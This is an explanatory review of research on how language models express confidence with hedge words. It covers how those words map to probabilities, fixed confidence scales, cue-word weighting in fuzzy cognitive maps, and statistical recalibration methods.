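Answers given with the same confidence word can vary in accuracy even if a model uses the word consistently. A model might write "likely" whenever it is about 70% sure, but be overconfident on hard questions. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tried to separate inconsistent word use from miscalibrated confidence by comparing hedges with the model's own confidence instead of with correctness.

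They estimated this confidence from how well repeated answers agreed. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled 20 more responses to the same question, and another model judged whether each response contradicted the sentence. A sentence that none of the responses contradicted scored 1. Each hedge's value was the average score of the sentences containing it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

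The figures for Qwen3-32B show how much the meaning of a confidence word could vary. SimpleQA and PopQA contain questions about obscure facts, AmbigNQ contains general questions, and MMLU and SciQ contain exam-style questions.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | AmbigNQ | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
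| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's answers agreed far more often when it said "possibly" on SciQ than when it said "likely" on SimpleQA. But within each of the 11 datasets, "likely" had a higher value than "possibly". For this model, the words were better at ranking answers to similar questions than at expressing a fixed level of confidence.

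Across the 13 models, predicting a sentence's agreement score from its hedge gave an average error of 0.12 using the hedge's value from the same dataset and 0.20 using its value from another. In 12 of the models, the value of a single hedge varied more between datasets than the values of different hedges varied within one dataset. Accuracy showed the same pattern, but overconfidence on hard questions can't be the whole explanation, because the hedges also shifted relative to the models' own consistency.

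The rankings seem much more stable than those Liu and colleagues found, with a median correlation of 0.77 between datasets, but most of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the median fell to 0.39. Some of the remaining disorder is harmless, because near-synonyms can swap places. For Qwen3-32B, the values of "probably" and "likely" never differed by more than 0.05. A short list of clearly different phrases would avoid many of these swaps.

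Stability alone isn't enough, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across datasets, at 0.12, but its hedges varied by only 8% within a dataset. If nearly every word goes with high agreement, a word's value can't change much from one dataset to another.

Averages also hide errors in single answers. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although none of the 20 extra responses contradicted the claim. Sentences with "uncertain" had an average score of 0.35 on that dataset. Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt telling four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, but it didn't help, and the values of different hedges became more alike in all four.

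### How models and people read the words

A model may use confidence words inconsistently in its answers even if it can translate them into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested only the translation in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave 19 models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked each model ten times for the probability of each expression on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

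On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. They agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. Some people read that word as close to zero and others as close to 50.

The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, a difference of roughly five points per word. So if a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may infer a smaller risk than the model would state as a number.

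Petridis and colleagues then gave a model a random number, such as 83, and asked for a matching phrase. In a separate query, they asked the model to turn its phrase back into a number. A model that always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by 5.0, but four smaller models were off by more than 25.

Some of this error is unavoidable. A model that returns only k evenly spaced values will be off by at least 25/k points on average, because a random number lies, on average, a quarter of a level's width from the middle of its level. With ten equal levels, that is 2.5 points, so the best models were only a few points worse than a perfect ten-level scale. Their confidence words had fairly stable meanings, at least for one wording of the request and with no question attached.

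Asking for an explanation usually made a model's translations more consistent, but sometimes it confused the model. In one response, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

Context also changes how people read these words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. In one study it describes, people gave the same expression a higher probability for common events than for rare ones. Similarly, the models' hedges had higher values on easier questions.

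According to Petridis and colleagues, Belém and colleagues found that models assign a hedge a higher probability when they believe the statement it describes, and that this effect is much larger than in people. This is a problem for researchers who use one model to score another's hedges, because the score may partly reflect whether the scoring model agrees with the answer.

### A fixed list without numbers

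A fixed list removes rare phrases and most near-synonyms, but it leaves the meaning of each word up to the model. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five labels: "certain", "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure", "mostly guessing" and "no idea". It used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions.

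The researchers had to assign a number to each confidence label themselves. They first used the accuracy of the answers that carried the label, but this meant using the same answers to define the scores and to test them. They then replaced those values with a fixed table that didn't depend on the answers.

They also asked the model for a number from 0 to 100 and, in a third prompt, let it answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), so answering has a higher expected score than passing only when p is above two-thirds.

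The labels and numbers had a rank correlation of only 0.13, far below the 0.60 minimum that the researchers had set in advance for treating them as the same measure. The labels correlated slightly better with whether the model would answer (0.25) than the numbers did (−0.07). About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models declined to answer 27% of those questions.

This is a poor result for both formats, but it doesn't show that the words caused the disagreement. The numbers varied so little that no other rating could have matched them closely. Kumaran found closer agreement between numbers and labelled ranges on SimpleQA, but used larger models, so the difference can't be attributed to the ranges.

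### Where word-to-number tables come from

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared a table based on how people read the words with tables based on how often a model is right when it uses them. Their human table combines earlier psychological studies and covers 115 expressions. They showed the models the list of expressions without the numbers, then used the table to score each answer's confidence, averaging the values if an answer contained several expressions.

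The human table gave useful rankings in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. It failed for GPT-4o on the GSM8K maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance.

Duan and colleagues then fitted a table of values to each model's graded answers. A program adjusted the value of each confidence expression so that correct answers got high scores and wrong ones got low scores. This raised the AUROC for GPT-4o on GSM8K to about 0.6. On science questions, tables fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.72.

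The title refers to the most striking difference between the tables, the value of "very likely", which is 0.853 in the human table and 0.355 in the one fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions. "Likely" has values of 0.655 and 0. But the fitted values probably aren't probabilities. All 11 that the paper lists are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to 1, as rescaled ranks would. The 0.355 suggests that GPT-4o used "very likely" for relatively weak answers, but not that only 36% of those answers were correct.

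A table can also be used to train a model. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, chose these nine levels with the help of a review of how people read probability words:

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–0.10 | "impossible" |
| 0.10–0.20 | "almost impossible" |
| 0.20–0.30 | "unlikely" |
| 0.30–0.40 | "somewhat doubtful" |
| 0.40–0.55 | "possible" |
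| 0.55–0.70 | "likely" |
| 0.70–0.80 | "quite likely" |
| 0.80–0.90 | "very likely" |
| 0.90–1.00 | "certain" |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and estimated the confidence in each answer from the share of the others that didn't contradict it. They used a table to convert this share into a hedge, so 0.6 became "likely". Another model rewrote the answer to include the hedge, and the researchers trained the original model on the rewritten answers. They didn't need an answer key because they wanted the hedges to match the model's own consistency.

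The same table helped to score the results. GPT-5 read each new answer and assigned its wording a number D from 0 to 1, following the table. The researchers estimated the confidence C by sampling again. For an answer with one claim, the score is

1 − |D − C|

An answer that sounds 95% certain but has a confidence of only 0.30 scores 0.35. The researchers averaged the scores within each of ten confidence bands and then across the bands, so that the most common level of confidence wouldn't dominate. A perfect average is 1, and hedges unrelated to confidence score about 0.5.

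| OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Before training, prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| After training with hedges | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to predict a number instead | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The model trained only on PopQA questions, but nearly all of the improvement carried over to the other two datasets. All three contain short factual questions, so this is an easier test than moving from maths to law. The numerical version did slightly better, although it used an added component to predict the number instead of writing it as text.

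Eikema and colleagues also replaced all nine hedges with others, such as "maybe" for "possible" and "good chance" for "quite likely". The score on PopQA was 0.80 both with the new hedges and when the training data mixed the two sets. So the model could learn a meaning for each phrase, and the choice of phrases hardly mattered.

A high score doesn't show that people will understand the hedges, because the same table defines both the training and the scoring. After training, the model used "impossible" in about a third of its answers to PopQA. In the table, this means few of the model's other answers agreed, but a reader would more naturally take "It is impossible that she directed the film" as a firm denial. The score also doesn't measure correctness, so a model that consistently repeats a wrong answer can get a perfect score for calling it "certain".

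### Whether stated ranges solve the problem

Stating a range in the prompt removes the need for a table, but the definition helps only if the model follows it.

The ranges that common prompts assign to confidence words don't always match ordinary English. The table below compares the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with a survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider that Liu and Cohan used to check their scoring. The last column gives the range containing the middle half of survey answers.

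| Phrase | Range in the prompt | Median human reading | Middle half of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chances are slight" | 0.2–0.3 | 0.10 | 0.10–0.20 |
| "Unlikely" | 0.3–0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.30 |
| "Better than even" | 0.5–0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.60 |
| "Likely" | 0.6–0.7 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| "Very good chance" | 0.7–0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75–0.90 |
| "Highly likely" | 0.8–0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.95 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90–0.98 |

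A model that ignored the prompt's ranges and followed the median reading would call a 20% chance "unlikely", which a program would record as 0.35, and an 80% chance a "very good chance", recorded as 0.75. Both errors move the score towards 0.5. People who see "unlikely" without its range may also misread it, taking it to mean 20% when the prompt defined it as 30% to 40%.

In Yoon and colleagues' comparison, adding ranges made little difference to calibration, which is some reason to doubt that models rely heavily on them. The models may have gone mostly by a phrase's ordinary meaning or its position in the list. However, the reasoning models usually did better with the ranges.

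Labelled ranges also didn't stop those models' calibration from getting worse on harder questions. Between TriviaQA and the harder NonambigQA, average ECE rose by 0.17 with labelled ranges, 0.16 with phrases alone and 0.18 with bare numbers. The increase was about the same whether or not the scale had a numerical definition. The objection to keyword levels therefore combines two problems. Stated ranges remove the ambiguity about which number a word stands for, at least for a program that reads the output. Neither ranges nor bare numbers make the model equally good at judging its own answers on every kind of question.

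An experiment could test whether a model follows the numerical ranges that a prompt assigns to confidence phrases. Researchers would fix a set of answers and ask the model to rate each one twice, using the same phrases with different ranges. "Likely" would mean 0.6–0.7 in one prompt and 0.7–0.8 in the other, with the neighbouring phrases shifted to match. If the model follows the ranges, it would change its phrase for many answers and keep roughly the same numerical confidence. A model that relies on the ordinary English meanings would keep the same phrase, so its recorded confidence would rise by 0.1.

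Running the test on several datasets would also show how much of the drift comes from the words. Researchers would ask the model for numbers from 0 to 100 in addition to phrases, group the numbers into the same ranges, and compare how much the accuracy at each level changes between datasets. If accuracy changes more for the phrases than for the grouped numbers, the objection applies even to lists that give each phrase a range. If both change by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be how the model judges its answers.

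## Rating the strength of a relation from cue words in a text

A language model can also judge words that someone else wrote. If an article states that parking fees "sharply reduced" traffic, the model can use "sharply" to rate the strength of the link between fees and traffic.

This rating measures how strongly the writer describes the link, which may differ from the link's actual strength. A columnist can write that something fell "sharply" when it fell 2%. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes the strength of a claim from the evidence for it, and notes that confident language doesn't prove a claim is overstated.

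### From a sentence to a number

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model finds a relation in the text and its direction.
2. It quotes the words that signal the strength of the relation.
3. It chooses a level from a fixed list.
4. A program looks up the number for that level.

A developer might ask a model for any number from −1 to 1 to rate each link in this invented sentence: "The new parking fees sharply reduced traffic in the old town and may have slightly increased sales in nearby shops." The model might give −0.8 for traffic and 0.3 for sales in one run, and −0.7 and 0.15 in the next. The developer can't tell whether the model interpreted the sentence differently the second time or just assigned different numbers to the same interpretation. The 0.15 could also reflect the doubt in "may".

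Now suppose the prompt lists the levels "weak", "moderate", "strong" and "very strong", which the program converts to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The prompt also includes a separate field for certainty.

| Link | Quoted words | Level | Weight | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to traffic | "sharply reduced" | Strong | −0.75 | Stated as fact |
| Fees to sales | "slightly increased" | Weak | 0.25 | "May have" |

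A reader can find "sharply reduced" in the article and decide whether "strong" is a fair label. If a second run gives "moderate" and quotes the same words, the model interpreted "sharply" differently. If the second run quotes other words, the model relied on a different part of the text. The developer can also change the number for "strong" later and recalculate every weight without running the model again.

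Much of this benefit comes from the quotation, which a developer could also request alongside a free number. The levels add a fixed rule for converting labels to numbers, but they lose any difference between words in the same level, such as "sharply" and "considerably". The prompt also needs a default level for sentences with no intensity word, such as "The fees reduced traffic".

### Weights in fuzzy cognitive maps

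Fuzzy cognitive maps need a rating like this for every arrow. The weight of an arrow runs from −1 to 1, and its size represents the strength of the causal link. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, explain how a program uses the weights to simulate the system. Each concept has a state between 0 (inactive) and 1 (active). If Cᵢ(t) is the state of concept i at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from concept i to concept j, the next state of concept j is

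Cⱼ(t + 1) = Φ(Σ Cᵢ(t) × wᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all the concepts, and Φ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the calculation until the states stop changing or enter a loop, called a limit cycle. Researchers treat this final pattern as the answer to a what-if question.

Suppose the fees lower traffic with a weight of −0.75 and new housing raises it with a weight of 0.6. If both causes are active, the sum for traffic is −0.15. With a simple version of Φ that gives 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, traffic switches off. If the model had rated "sharply" as only moderate, with a weight of −0.5, the sum would be 0.1 and traffic would switch on. But if the fees were the only cause, any negative weight would switch traffic off, so the strength rating wouldn't matter.

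Panda and colleagues use three sets of instructions to have a language model build a map from a text. The model first lists the nouns, then keeps those that can increase or decrease and have causal links to others. Finally, it uses the verb that connects two concepts to set the sign and weight of the arrow between them, and quotes the text.

Quoting the source sentence helps a reader find mistakes. In one example, the paper describes the link from "lack of citations" to "difficulty discerning truth" as negative. But according to the quoted sentence, the lack of citations "makes it difficult to discern truth", so more of the first means more of the second, and the link should be positive by the paper's definition. The sentence also contains no word for degree, and the verb alone gives little guidance on whether the weight should be 0.4 or 0.9.

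These systems use only part of the cue-word procedure, because the model outputs a number directly instead of a level. The papers include no fixed table of levels that would give two links with the same verb the same weight.

### What the map papers tested

Panda and colleagues compared one of their model's maps with a human-made map of the same paragraph, taken from an article about ChatGPT by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. The model's map had five concepts and six arrows, while the human's had four concepts and five arrows. On the concepts they shared, both maps settled into the same two-step cycle. This is only weak evidence that the model's weights are right, because maps with quite different weights can produce the same cycle.

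The choice of concepts may matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a map with 15 concepts from the full article, and GPT-4.1 produced one with 20 using the same instructions. The combined map had 24, so the two models shared 11. The strength of a link can be compared between two runs only if the link appears in both.

The same researchers' *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* gives similar evidence. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro map an essay about the risk of war between the United States and China. The map had 10 arrows when the model read the essay whole, and 42 when it read the essay in 16 pieces and the researchers merged the results. The experiments vary how the text is divided, but not how the model sets the weights. In one map that the researchers derived by further calculation, two weights were greater than 1 in magnitude. Reducing them to a magnitude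 of 1 didn't change the outcome.

None of the group's three papers compares weights based on wording with an alternative, such as human ratings, fixed levels or equal weights for every arrow. *The Agentic Leash* includes maps from a simpler prompt, but doesn't measure which prompt gave more accurate weights. A basic test would be to replace every positive weight with 1 and every negative weight with −1, then run the map again. If the final pattern stayed the same, the strength ratings would have made no difference to it.

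*Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* comes closest to testing the weights. The researchers started with an existing map of depression with 14 concepts and 180 arrows. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the map in words and then rebuilt it from the description. For example, the arrow from "loss of appetite" to "fatigue or loss of energy" had a weight of 0.8. The model wrote that the first "strongly causes" the second and later converted that phrase back to 0.8.

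| Map of depression | Arrows | Average error in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | – |
| Rebuilt from a detailed description | 178 | 0.08 |
| Rebuilt from a more natural description | 89 | 0.23 |

Each average error is the published total error divided by the 182 possible arrows between 14 concepts. An error of 0.08 is small, so the model could store a weight in words and recover it quite accurately. However, Gemini both wrote and read the words, so the result shows that it used them consistently, but not that it would assign "strongly" the weight another writer intended.

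When the model rewrote the description to sound more natural, half of the arrows disappeared. It also replaced three concepts with their opposites, such as "loss of appetite" with "appetite", which reversed the sign of 27 arrows. The 0.23 in the table was calculated after correcting for these reversals.

The researchers report that most of the strong links were preserved. But in a smaller map of six closely linked concepts, at least two arrows with a weight of 0.8 were missing from both reconstructions. The remaining weights also became less varied. In the version rebuilt from natural text, 14 of the 20 arrows had a weight of 0.8, and the rest were 0.5 or 0.9. Most published text is closer to the natural description than to the detailed one, so a model reading an ordinary article may have only a few levels of strength to recover.

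### Weights from data instead of wording

Weights can also be fitted to data instead of taken from cue words. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, had Qwen2.5-32B read 1,505 Greek hotel reviews and score how positive each was about nine aspects of the stay and the stay as a whole. A program then adjusted the weights from the nine aspects to overall satisfaction so that the map predicted satisfaction as well as possible. Staff got the largest weight, 0.65, and check-in the smallest, 0.13.

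Kafantaris compared the predictions from these weights with those of other methods. On reviews that the program hadn't used, the map explained 79.5% of the variation in satisfaction, compared with 66.9% for linear regression. Three standard machine-learning methods did better than the map in a separate comparison, but they don't produce a causal diagram.

The satisfaction scores came from the same model and the same reviews as the aspect scores, so some of the fit could reflect the model's own scoring habits. Kafantaris warns that the map could pass these tests even with invalid labels, and got good results from a much smaller model that turned out to have invented and mislabelled some aspects. Predicted satisfaction also correlated at 0.61 with an outside measure, the official TripAdvisor rating, among the 63 hotels with at least five reviews.

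The learned weight of 0.65 for staff describes how satisfaction varies with opinions of staff across many reviews, whatever cue words the guests used. A single essay about war or parking fees doesn't provide such data, so a developer who wants weights from it has to rely on its wording or on outside knowledge.

### Fixed lists of cue words

Some systems tie strength levels to particular words. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) trained a classifier on 3,061 sentences to sort scientific conclusions by the strength of their claims.

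| Level | Typical cue words |
|---|---|
| Causal | "increase", "lead to", "effective in", or "can" with a causal verb |
| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" |
| Correlational | "associated with", "predictor", "linked with" |
| None | No claim of either kind |

The levels describe how far a writer commits to a causal claim, not the size of the effect, so "slightly increases" and "doubles" both count as causal. The levels suit the researchers' purpose of finding causal language in 81,132 conclusions, but they would be a poor source of weights for a cognitive map. The middle levels are also hard for some models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT had particular difficulty with causal claims softened by hedges.

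Vasileiou and Derendiaeva (2026), in *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation*, assign numbers to cue words. Their system extracts arguments from disaster-planning documents and gives each one a starting strength that depends partly on the strongest modal verb. They use "modal verb" loosely to mean words of obligation and possibility.

| Modality | Words on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|
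| Strong | "must", "shall", "require", "will", "mandate" | 1.0 |
| Weak | "may", "could", "might" | 0.5 |
| Absent | None of these words | 0.3 |

The starting strength is the average of this score and four others, which measure contradictions, the actor's power, typical vocabulary, and links to known policy documents. Changing "may" to "must" therefore raises the starting strength by only 0.1.

The word "should" is on neither list, so "Councils should consult residents" gets 0.3, while the weaker recommendation "Councils may consult residents" gets 0.5. This is probably an oversight, because the instructions for extracting arguments include "should" among the modal verbs that the model must preserve. "Will" is also a problem, because it scores 1.0 in predictions such as "The river will flood" as well as in commitments. Anyone can find these errors by checking the lists, and a developer can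 fix them in minutes. Similar errors would be much harder to notice in scores that a model chose freely.

Vasileiou and Derendiaeva tested how well the system's rules identify which arguments support or attack each other, using human annotations as the reference. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of predicted relations that are right with the share of true relations that the system finds. The rules scored 0.73, compared with about 0.40 for a language model that received the arguments and short definitions. But the model didn't receive the features that the rules used, and the annotation guide relied on the same theory as the rules. The researchers didn't compare the strength scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 with human ratings or with any other set of numbers.

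### Ten intensity words, five numbers

If a developer has no table of values, the model has to assign a value to each intensity word. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Daniel Tabach measured how Claude Haiku 4.5 does this. The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of time for that task. Tabach tested ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", with 30 runs each.

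The ten words produced only five medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, with no variation between runs. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than the four weaker words. The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. The numbers still followed the intended order fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.845.

The 50% may have little to do with the weak words. This prompt didn't state the current share, and Tabach didn't test an instruction without an intensity word, so the model might answer 50% to any mild request for an increase. Tabach also didn't compare the model's answers with people's, and people too might disagree on whether "marginally" is less than "mildly".

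Stating the current share changed the effect of the words. When it was 0% or 5%, the stronger words gave results about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. At 50%, the gap was 5 points, and at 75% all ten words gave 80%. Some of this narrowing is sensible, because a task that already takes up 75% of the time has little room to grow. But the model's behaviour near the limit was erratic. At 89%, it never changed the share with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", but raised it in 28 of 30 runs with "drastically".

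Choosing an action is a different task from rating a text, and this result comes from one small model. Still, a developer who asks a model for strength scores without fixed levels should check that "moderately" scores higher than "slightly". A fixed table that assigns each word a level guarantees that order. It could also put the four weakest words in one level, which would lose no distinction that Haiku made in the first test. However, the table would ignore context, and a "slight" rise in a patient's temperature may not call for the same score as a "slight" rise in a city's population.

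### How strongly "must" affects a judgement

A model can also give a cue word too much weight. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that described no real obligation. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", meaning that it expresses a duty. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the sentences without the added words and 98% with them. For the other five models in the main comparison, the share of yes answers rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%.

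People also responded to the words, but less strongly than GPT-4o did. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating of everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 when the sentences included such a word. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

Whether a model is wrong to respond to the cue word depends on the question it is asked. "You must bring an umbrella" is worded as a duty, even though nobody is actually obliged to bring one. A model should respond to "must" if it is rating the wording, but not if it is judging what people are obliged to do. Park and colleagues asked about the meaning of the sentence in context, which could refer to either.

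Their results for negated sentences are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4o also answered yes for 98% of everyday sentences with phrases such as "must not". A prohibition is a kind of duty, so yes can be a correct answer to their question. But a model that treats "must" and "must not" alike when rating strength would get the direction wrong.

The effect also depended on the prompt. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence requires compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. In 110 scenarios where someone could not fulfil an obligation, the words made little difference to whether models answered that the person still had to comply.

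Including examples in the prompt also helped. In a separate test, six models on average judged 88% of the everyday sentences with added words to be obligations. This fell to 41% when the prompt included two examples of real obligations and two of sentences that only sounded like obligations, and to 28% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. For sentences about real duties, the share stayed at 95%. A prompt for rating causal links could similarly include a few sentences in which a strong word doesn't signal a strong link.

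### Negation, quotation and rhetoric

A program that only searches for keywords makes more basic errors. In the invented sentences below, the rule gives the level "strong" to any link with "sharply" or "dramatically".

| Sentence | What the rule misses |
|---|---|
| "The fees did not sharply reduce traffic." | The writer denies a strong effect |
| "Shopkeepers claim that the fees dramatically reduced sales." | The claim belongs to the shopkeepers |
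| "If the fees had sharply reduced traffic, the buses would be on time." | The writer implies that traffic did not fall sharply |
| "Who still believes that the fees dramatically improved the town?" | The question expresses disbelief |

Simple rules for handling negation solve only some of these cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might" and "clearly" in models' explanations of moral verdicts. Its program ignores a word if "not", "never" or a similar word appears among the three tokens before it. This rule catches "not clearly" but misses "could not", where the negation comes after the cue word, so the program would count "The committee could not agree" as a hedge.

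Ignoring a negated word also isn't enough to rate strength correctly. If the program drops "sharply" from "did not sharply reduce traffic", it still finds "reduce" and may assign the default level. But the sentence could mean that traffic fell slightly or that it didn't fall at all. The best output would be a separate label for unclear strength, which is easier to add to a list of levels than to a number scale.

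The same program doesn't exclude quoted text. The researchers checked some explanations by hand and found that quotations were rare and had little effect. Leaving quotations in is reasonable for short explanations by a model, but news articles and policy reports often quote people the writer disagrees with, so a system that reads them has to record who makes each claim.

A language model can use the whole sentence, which should help with all of these cases but doesn't guarantee a better score. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, labelled 949 scientific sentences as uncertain, neutral or certain and compared five automatic methods with their labels. One method counted words from a list of 540 hedges, and another had GPT-4 discuss the wording and give a score from 1 to 100. Two smaller models trained on labelled sentences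 matched the researchers' labels much more closely than either of these methods. The GPT-4 scores date from September 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It still suggests that a developer with a few hundred labelled sentences should use them to test any cue-word method before relying on it.

Another problem is that longer texts often describe the same link several times in different words. Shao and Sourati gave each paper the score of its least certain sentence, since averaging hid the few uncertain sentences among many neutral ones. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* instead counted a conclusion as causal if any sentence in it was. A paper that writes "reduces" in one sentence and "may reduce" in the next would look cautious by the first method and confident by the second. A developer has to choose such a rule for strength ratings too, and can change it later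 if they keep the quotation and level for each sentence.

A model may also rate a text by its subject instead of its wording. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 120B rated claims in articles from the formal sciences as the strongest and those from the humanities and social sciences as the weakest. Mathematical articles do use fewer hedges, so the ratings could be accurate, but the paper notes that a model might also use the topic as an indirect cue. Asking for a quotation doesn't rule this out, because a model can choose a level from the topic and then find a word that fits. A developer can test for this by keeping the cue word, changing the topic, for example from "The drug sharply reduced pain" to "The poem sharply reduced boredom", and checking whether the level changes.

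## Turning reported levels into calibrated probabilities

A developer can grade a sample of the model's answers and use the share of correct answers at each keyword level as that level's probability. This replaces any number that a prompt or survey assigned to the level. If a model calls 100 answers "highly likely" and 78 are correct, the program records every later "highly likely" as 0.78.

This correction is a lookup table with one entry per level. Each entry is an estimate from n graded answers. If the true accuracy at that level is a, the standard error of the estimate is

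√(a × (1 − a) / n)

Suppose the developer has 500 graded answers, the model uses every value on the scale equally often, and 80% of the answers at each value are correct.

| Values on the scale | Graded answers per value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 21 | About 24 | 0.08 |
| 101 | About 5 | 0.18 |

With five levels, about 19 in 20 estimates fall within 0.08 of the true accuracy. With 101 values and only five answers for each, all five answers for a value have a one-in-three chance of being correct, in which case the table records a probability of 1. A 101-value table would need 10,100 graded answers, or 100 per value, to be as precise as the five-level table.

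The developer also needs separate graded answers to test the table. On the answers used to build it, the average confidence at each level equals the accuracy by construction, so the calibration error is zero even if the table works poorly on new answers.

Real models don't use a scale evenly, which weakens the case for levels. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 used 21 values, but three of them made up 85% of its reports. Out of 500 answers, those three values would average about 142 each, enough for a standard error of 0.03. The other 18 would average about four each, so the developer would have to merge them. Keyword levels can have the same problem. Magistral Small rated about 92% of its answers "almost certain", which would leave 40 of 500 answers for the other nine levels.

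### Smoother corrections for numbers

A numeric score doesn't need a separate estimate for every value. Platt scaling fits one curve to all the graded answers:

corrected score = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here c is the stated confidence, logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if a is 0.5 and b is −0.2, the curve changes 0.90 to 0.71, 0.95 to 0.78 and 0.99 to 0.89. All 500 answers help to estimate the two constants, so even a score that appears only twice gets a reasonable correction. The program has to cap scores just below 100% first, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

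Temperature scaling uses the same curve without b. It can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so if a model reports 0.95 and is right 30% of the time, the correction can lower the score only to 0.5.

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the curve. It finds the best-fitting steps that never go down as confidence rises. If answers rated 85 are right more often than answers rated 90, it gives both ratings the same probability. Histogram binning, the numeric version of the lookup table, groups the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide, requires at least ten answers per bin, but at 80% accuracy, ten answers still leave a standard error of 0.13.

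*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares all four corrections on stated confidence from small models. The researchers fitted each correction on half the scores and measured ECE on the other half.

| Correction | Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
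| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling did better than histogram binning in all four cases, and on MMLU histogram binning made calibration worse. A likely reason, given in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), is that histogram binning and isotonic regression estimate more quantities than Platt scaling, so they more easily fit chance patterns in a small set of graded answers.

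When the original scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, an almost flat curve can still reach an ECE of 0.008 by assigning every answer a probability close to the model's average accuracy.

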